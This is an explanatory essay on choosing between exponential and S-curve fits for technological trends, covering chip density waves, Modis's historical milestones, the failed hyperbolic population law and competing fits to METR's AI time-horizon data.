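Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked for such curves within the history of the integrated circuit. For each year from 1959 to 2013, they took the densest chip from Fairchild or Intel. They counted transistors per square millimetre, because transistors per chip also rise when chips get bigger. A model of two joined exponentials gave doubling times of 17 months up to the early 1970s and 33 months afterwards, but it underestimated every density after 1999.

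They then fitted sums of logistic curves to the logarithm of density. A sum of six curves fitted best, even on a score that penalises extra parameters. Over a typical curve, density rose about tenfold in six years and then hardly changed for at least three.

| Midpoint of the wave | Years from 10% to 90% | Density at the end, per mm² | Gain over the previous wave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1966 | 6.1 | 18 | |
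| 1972 | 5.5 | 350 | 19-fold |
| 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 | 8-fold |
| 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 | 11-fold |
| 1999 | 4.9 | 680,000 | 22-fold |
| 2008 | 9.5 | about 9 million | 13-fold |

(The paper prints a final density of 10^9.95 for the last wave, but gives a confidence interval of 10^6.9 to 10^7.0. The table assumes that 9.95 is a misprint for 6.95.)

Burg and Ausubel link the waves to particular advances, such as the first commercial planar transistor in 1959 and lithography with deep ultraviolet lasers in the 1990s. They say their results cast doubt on an exponential process. Averaged over all six waves, though, the growth is a doubling about every 27 months, with no obvious trend in the gains. This is close to what Kurzweil describes, except that all six waves fall within what he counts as a single paradigm.

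The forecast depends on how many waves are fitted. Burg and Ausubel also tried two, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008, and this model also fitted better than the joined exponentials. Its 29-year spacing suggests another midpoint around 2037, whereas the spacing of about eight years between the six waves suggests one around 2016. They also draw an S-curve through the six midpoints, which they call a "speculative leap", and conclude that density may saturate after one or two more waves. Six points are weak evidence for this, and Intel stopped publishing the necessary figures in 2014. The slower last wave is better evidence that miniaturisation was getting harder.

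### Modis and Kurzweil on the same milestones

The forecaster Theodore Modis applied the logistic curve to all of history. In 2002 he compiled 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, using 13 sources. Kurzweil used the same data in *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence of accelerating change, whereas Modis concluded that the acceleration was about to end.

Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, explains his measure. He takes the importance of a milestone to be the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all the milestones are equally important, so the added complexity is inversely proportional to the gap:

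added complexity = constant/(years to the next milestone)

The complexity figures are therefore just the dates in another form. Modis fits curves to them by milestone number instead of by year, since the events crowd together so much towards the present. The logistic and the exponential fit about equally well, except that the exponential is too high for the most recent point. Their forecasts are very different:

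| Next milestones after the Internet | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | 2033 | 2078 | 2146 | 2270 | 2515 |
| Exponential | 2009 | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 |

In the exponential version, each gap between milestones is a little under half as long as the one before. The gaps add up to a finite time, so infinitely many milestones would have happened by about 2022. Modis takes the lack of any milestone after the Internet as evidence for the logistic version.

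Modis later changed the count. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he treats the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet and expects the next around 2050–2052. AI was a plausible choice, because his earlier update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, had suggested AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering for the milestone of 2033. But 2023 is ten years earlier than the logistic predicted and 14 years later than the exponential predicted. This is hardly a success for the logistic, though the exponential did worse, since its other four milestones are missing too.

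The predictions depend more on the choice of events than on the choice of curve. On the list that Kurzweil used, the last milestones are the Renaissance, the Industrial Revolution, modern physics, a cluster with DNA and the transistor, and the Internet. The gaps between them are 314, 125, 50 and 45 years, so they shrink by a factor of 2.5 twice and then by only 1.1. If Modis had dated the Internet to 1970, soon after its forerunner ARPANET started, instead of 1995, the last gap would have been 20 years and would have shrunk by a factor of 2.5 again. He dates events by when society began to feel their effects, which is reasonable, but most of the evidence for a slowdown comes from this one date.

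Modis admits that choosing milestones is subjective and tries to reduce this by combining lists. For the 2025 paper he wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates, and one of his lists of 25 milestones came from ChatGPT. He groups the events into clusters and uses the average date of each, which puts the First World War in a cluster dated 1896. He also says every milestone before the Renaissance follows a purely exponential trend, so more data on early history can't settle the dispute.

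Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, had many complaints about how Modis and the Russian physicist Alexander Panov selected and dated their events. He took their results seriously only after comparing them. Panov had compiled his own list of 20 events without using a single source in common with Modis, yet both lists fit nearly the same hyperbola:

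milestones per year = C/(t* − t)

The fit to the Modis list gives a C of 2.1 and a singularity date t* of 2029, and the fit to Panov's list gives 1.9 and 2027. Both fits explain more than 99.8% of the variation. Korotayev says Kurzweil was wrong to call this pattern exponential, and Korotayev is right if the curve is plotted against calendar time. An exponential in milestone number, like the one Modis fitted, is a hyperbola in calendar time.

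The agreement is impressive, but it may reflect how people summarise history more than history itself. If someone picks events roughly 4 billion, 2 billion and 1 billion years ago, and so on down to the last few decades, the gap halves each time, which automatically produces the hyperbola, with a singularity close to the date of writing. Independent sources don't remove this problem, because Modis and Panov worked at almost the same time. A list compiled in 1900 that still gave a singularity near 2030 would be much better evidence.

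Korotayev interprets the date, around 2029, as a sign that acceleration is ending, mainly because of what happened to world population. He doesn't expect explosive growth then.

### How the population law failed

The 1960 population fit that gave a singularity in 2026 was the work of Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They found that world population from the year 1 to 1958 closely followed a hyperbola, with an infinite value on Friday, 13 November 2026. Korotayev uses a rounded version, with N in millions:

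N = 215,000/(2027 − t)

The hyperbolic formula for world population gives 3.8 billion people for 1970, close to the true figure of 3.7 billion. For 2015 it gives 17.9 billion, when the world had about 7.4 billion. Population growth began to drop below the hyperbola in the early 1970s and has since looked more and more logistic.

The law had a plausible mechanism behind it. Sandberg describes a model of Korotayev's in which population (N) grows logistically, but technology (T) sets the ceiling:

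dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

People and technology reinforce each other, as in Kremer's model. If population stays close to its ceiling, N is about bT, and substituting this into the second equation gives dN/dt = cN², whose solution is a hyperbola. A population can therefore stay near its ceiling throughout its history and still grow faster than exponentially, as long as its growth keeps raising the ceiling.

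The link from technology to population failed around 1970, with no earlier sign of this in two millennia of population totals. In what demographers call the demographic transition, parents had fewer children as child survival, incomes and schooling improved, so a greater capacity to support people no longer led to as much population growth.

Sandberg describes a 1979 model by Rein Taagepera in which extra people speed up technology only while the population is fairly small. This limit doesn't explain the slowdown by itself, because growth in the model then becomes double-exponential if resources are still available. The model's population levels off if resources run out, but birth rates fell in countries that were getting richer, which doesn't look like scarcity.

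The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that the feedback continued in another form, in which parents have fewer children and put more into each, and those children then contribute more to technology. This could explain why population growth slowed, but it implies that technology should have kept accelerating. Korotayev dates the end of the acceleration in world economic output to about 1973 as well, which counts against Heylighen's explanation if output is a fair guide to technology.

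## Choosing between an exponential and an S-curve from data

World population stopped following a hyperbolic curve, with no sign of the change in the earlier totals. Fitting a curve to computing power or AI capability poses the same problem, because an exponential and an S-curve look alike until the S-curve has risen much of the way to its ceiling. No procedure can remove this uncertainty, but a careful one can at least show how large it is and keep the choice of curve from depending on an arbitrary detail of the fit.

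### The procedure

1. Choose the measure and the error scale before fitting anything. Squared errors in the original units give the largest values almost all the weight. Predicting 180 minutes for a system that manages 200 adds 400 to the total, while predicting zero for a system that manages four minutes adds only 16. Squared errors in logarithms count a 10% miss equally at every level, which suits data that span several orders of magnitude.

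2. Fit every candidate curve to the same data with the same error scale. It helps if each curve adds one parameter to the one before. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) uses a family like this for epidemics: dW/dt = kW, then dW/dt = kW^φ with φ between zero and one, then a version with a ceiling. For AI, a forecaster should also allow φ above one, or the fit will exclude acceleration in advance.

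3. Penalise extra parameters, since a more flexible curve never fits worse. A common score is n ln(MSE) + 2p, where n is the number of observations, MSE the mean squared error and p the number of parameters, and lower is better. With 15 observations, one more parameter has to cut the mean squared error by more than 12% to pay for itself, or by 22% with the usual correction for small samples.

4. Report the whole range of ceilings that fit almost as well as the best one. If the range has no upper end, the data haven't ruled out an exponential. This step matters even when the fit looks excellent, because parameters can stay very uncertain while the curve follows the data closely.

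5. Score each curve on data that the fit didn't use. In a back-test, the forecaster goes back to a past date, fits the curve to what people knew then and compares the forecast with what happened. A forecast published before the data arrive is better still, because nobody can tune it to the result.

### Why early data say so little about the ceiling

Early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate and hardly any about the ceiling. To see how little, suppose a forecaster knows the growth rate and the starting level exactly, and growth started far below the ceiling. If E is the level an exponential would have reached by now, the logistic satisfies:

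1/W = 1/K + 1/E

The estimate of K therefore comes from the difference between 1/W and 1/E, which is tiny while W is still close to E. The table shows the ceiling that the forecaster would calculate after measuring W with an error of 10%:

| True share of the ceiling reached | W measured 10% too low | W measured 10% too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8% of the true ceiling | no ceiling at all |
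| 10% | 47% of the true ceiling | 11 times the true ceiling |
| 50% | 82% of the true ceiling | 1.2 times the true ceiling |
| 90% | 89% of the true ceiling | 1.1 times the true ceiling |

Simulations give a similar result for the halfway point. Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, reports some 35,000 logistic fits to simulated data, which he carried out with Alain Debecker. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling is below 20% with 90% confidence. (In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he gives 95% for what seems to be the same result, so the rule is approximate.)

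The rule is of limited use because a forecaster has to know that the curve is logistic and that growth has passed the halfway point, which is usually the thing in dispute. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and slows only after that. Below the halfway point, even an infinite number of perfect measurements would give no information about the ceiling. A logistic fit to the same data would still give a definite estimate of the ceiling, but only because the forecaster assumed the curve was logistic.

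Sandberg and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which they fitted five noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last of them at 27% of the ceiling. Over 500 trials, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These averages are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers started by assuming that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, so the average would have been exactly 1 even if the data had been uninformative. They also note that the uncertainty in a single trial is much larger.

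Fits made before the inflection also tend to underestimate the ceiling. They usually put the inflection close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues therefore recommend treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth meets strong resistance early and less later. Modis found the same bias in all fitting programs. He corrects for it by running several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. This is sensible but leaves a lot to the forecaster's judgement, and his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later.

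Forecasters of the COVID-19 pandemic made the same mistake on a larger scale. Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020), in *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, fitted S-curves early in the pandemic and estimated a final total of 1,760,569 cases in the United States, nearly all of them by mid-October 2020. Another study, from July 2020, forecast 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high, according to Sandberg and colleagues. Later waves and policy failures explain some of the error, but an accurate forecast would have had to account for them.

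### How exponential forecasts have done

Exponential forecasts have a better record, at least for the cost of technology. Farmer and Lafond back-tested them on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. At each past date they took the average rate of change over the previous five years and projected it forward from the latest cost. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

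The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon about as fast as the random-walk model predicts. They were roughly twice as large as they would be with independent yearly shocks, because good years tend to follow good years. Forecasts improved when Farmer and Lafond used more years of history, up to the 16 they tested in detail, which suggests rates of improvement were fairly stable. More than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast. S-curves would have that effect, but few of the records are long enough to test this explanation.

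The method gives a range of outcomes instead of a single curve. The price of solar panels had been falling by about 10% a year, and at that rate it would drop by about 80% between 2013 and 2030. Based on the size of past forecast errors, Farmer and Lafond still estimated a chance of about 5% that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

Their choice of technologies probably makes exponential forecasts look somewhat better than they are. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't fallen significantly over the whole record. Those 13 could include technologies that improved for a few years and then stalled, which are the cases where an exponential forecast does worst.

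Knowing more about the cause of progress may not help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared these forecasts with Wright's law, under which cost depends on how many units the industry has produced. Wright's law did only slightly better, and the two methods' errors were usually similar in direction and size.

### METR's exponential fit

METR's time horizons are the best-known data that researchers have fitted with both an exponential and an S-curve. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Thomas Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. They estimated how each AI model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The logistic function they used for this estimate describes success across tasks of different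 lengths and is unrelated to whether progress levels off over time.

They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date:

ln(horizon) = a + b × (release date)

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizons four to six times shorter but gives almost the same doubling time, 204 days.

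The slope of METR's time-horizon trend is more reliable than its level. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems, so the level depends heavily on whose times METR uses. But if METR had overestimated every horizon tenfold, the trend would reach any given milestone only about 1.9 years later.

The line reaches a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval covers noise in the data and some choices of method, but not changes in the trend. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to such changes and to doubts about how well the tasks represent real work. There was already a sign of change, since o3's horizon was significantly above the line, at nearly twice its value.

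*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports that METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, which fitted substantially worse than the exponential, and that METR's logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future.

### A logistic fit to the same data

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found that the inflection had already happened, on 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27 for their logistic and 340 for METR's exponential. Their table gives no units, but only minutes squared makes sense, so the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes.

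These figures are weak evidence about which curve is better, mainly because the errors are measured in minutes. An 18-minute error on GPT-2 would require predicting a horizon hundreds of times too long, but the same error is easy to make on a model with a horizon of two or three hours. A single 71-minute miss on a recent model would produce the exponential's entire error.

The logistic probably fits the older models very badly. Ge and colleagues don't print its ceiling, but a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection, and o3 stood at about 110 minutes seven weeks before that date. The ceiling should therefore be roughly three to four hours. With a ceiling of 3.5 hours, and a curve that passes through METR's value of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon doubles every 77 days in the early years. Running that curve backwards gives:

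| Model | Horizon on the logistic | METR's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 8 seconds | about 4 minutes |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 13 millionths of a second | 2 seconds |

The estimate for GPT-4 is off by a factor of about 30, but this adds only 15 to the total squared error of about 410 for all 15 models. The estimate for GPT-2 is off by a factor of 150,000, yet this adds almost nothing to the total.

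A logistic is hard to fit to these data on a logarithmic scale because its growth rate starts at k and only falls, whereas METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. The best-fitting logistic therefore has a ceiling so high that the curve is nearly exponential, which may be why METR's own logistic fit put the inflection so far away.

The comparison also uses curves fitted to minimise different errors. METR's line was fitted to minimise errors in logarithms, but Ge and colleagues score it in minutes against a curve fitted to minimise errors in minutes. A penalty for extra parameters can't correct this, because the logistic has only one more parameter than the exponential and would still score much better.

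Their second model shows how much this matters. It treats reasoning, which AI companies began to train into their models in 2024, as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying language model:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

The model's base and reasoning components each follow their own curve over time, and the reasoning component applies only to models trained to use reasoning. With S-curves for both components, the mean squared error was 204. With exponentials for both, it was 2,875, over eight times the error of METR's single exponential. But METR's exponential is a special case of the two-exponential model, with γ2 close to zero, so a fit that minimised squared error in minutes could not have done so much worse. Ge and colleagues instead fitted the model to the success or failure of individual tasks.

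The two-part model is still the more interesting of the proposals by Ge and colleagues. Unlike a single logistic, it allows progress to speed up when reasoning arrives. It puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026, after which progress levels off. But any model with two technologies and a ceiling on each has to level off eventually. As Ge and colleagues accept, the forecast therefore depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning comes along. As is usual with successive S-curves, this can't be determined from the fit.

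They acknowledge most of these problems. They call the comparison of errors unfair, note that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it, and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to replace them.

### Scoring the forecasts on later models

Later models give a fairer test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published eleven days before the date on the preprint, put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, already above a ceiling of three to four hours. METR has since measured time horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

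The table compares those two measurements with the values that the different curves imply. The second and third rows start from o3's 110 minutes, as Farmer and Lafond would, instead of from the fitted line. The third uses the faster doubling time of 143 days that Kwa and colleagues found for models from 2024.

| Forecast | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
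| METR's line since 2019 | 2.6 hours | 3.1 hours |
| The same growth rate, starting from o3 | 4.9 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Growth rate of 2024, starting from o3 | 7.7 hours | 10 hours |
| Logistic of Ge and colleagues | at most 3 to 4 hours | at most 3 to 4 hours |
| METR's measurement | about 12 hours | at least 16 hours |

The logistic clearly failed, since Opus 4.6's horizon is at least three times the curve's upper limit. METR had changed its methods in the meantime, moving to a suite of 228 tasks in January 2026 and correcting its values for recent models in March. Values from before and after these changes aren't strictly comparable, but the changes would have had to triple the result to account for the gap.

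METR's original line did no better, though, as its forecast for Opus 4.6 was too low by a factor of more than four. The two-part model of Ge and colleagues stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so it must have been too low as well. The later data are therefore evidence against an early plateau, but they don't support steady exponential growth since 2019. The best forecast in the table assumed that the faster growth of 2024 would continue, and even it was too low.

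Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend because it was based on only seven models. That was reasonable, but the same caution should have led them to widen their forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. The standard deviation of the yearly change in the logarithm of cost is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement.

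If the same relation held for time horizons, a doubling every 207 days (growth of 1.22 a year on a natural logarithmic scale) would imply a standard deviation of about 0.95. With six years of data, and given that good years tend to follow good years, the standard error of a forecast would be a factor of about 2.8 one year ahead and 12 three years ahead. The forecast of 4.9 hours for Opus 4.6 was too low by a factor of 2.4 after ten months, which is an ordinary error by this standard.

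The same calculation gives an 80% interval of roughly three years either side for the date of a one-month horizon, about four years ahead, compared with about one year either side in METR's forecast. The wider interval is only a rough guide, because none of the 53 technologies improved as fast as METR's horizons and the records are of costs, not capabilities. But it seems more realistic, given how far the first year's results were from the trend line.

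### When the test has a ceiling

A test suite can produce an S-curve even if AI progress doesn't slow. The share of tasks that a model solves can't exceed 100%, so a plot of that share over time has to level off. METR designed the time horizon to avoid this, since task length has no upper limit in principle. In practice, the longest tasks take about 30 hours. Once a model solves most of them, the task length at which it succeeds half the time depends on a handful of tasks or exceeds the length of every task in the suite.

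In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound. It also called its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol not robust. If the reported horizons stopped rising between 16 and 30 hours, nobody could tell from METR's chart whether AI progress had slowed or the tasks were too short to measure further progress.

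The scale can distort the curve at shorter task lengths too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

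The two statistical models were tested by leaving out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the results on them. Both did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures. The improvement came mostly from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

This doesn't overturn the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge. They plotted each model's underlying ability without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, the results matched METR's values almost perfectly (R² of 0.996). The flat stretch covers only a small part of a range that runs from seconds to many hours.

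The more serious problem is the lack of tasks longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that, without them, we can't tell whether the relationship between human time and difficulty is flat or steep beyond that point. If two-day tasks are barely harder for AI than one-day tasks, horizons will jump without any unusual gain in ability. If they are much harder, horizons will appear to level off while ability keeps rising as before.

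METR's data also can't exclude a fairly close ceiling. If time horizons followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of one working month, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have reached about 10% of the ceiling, and its horizon would be about 10% below the exponential. METR's correction in March 2026 changed some values by twice that much.
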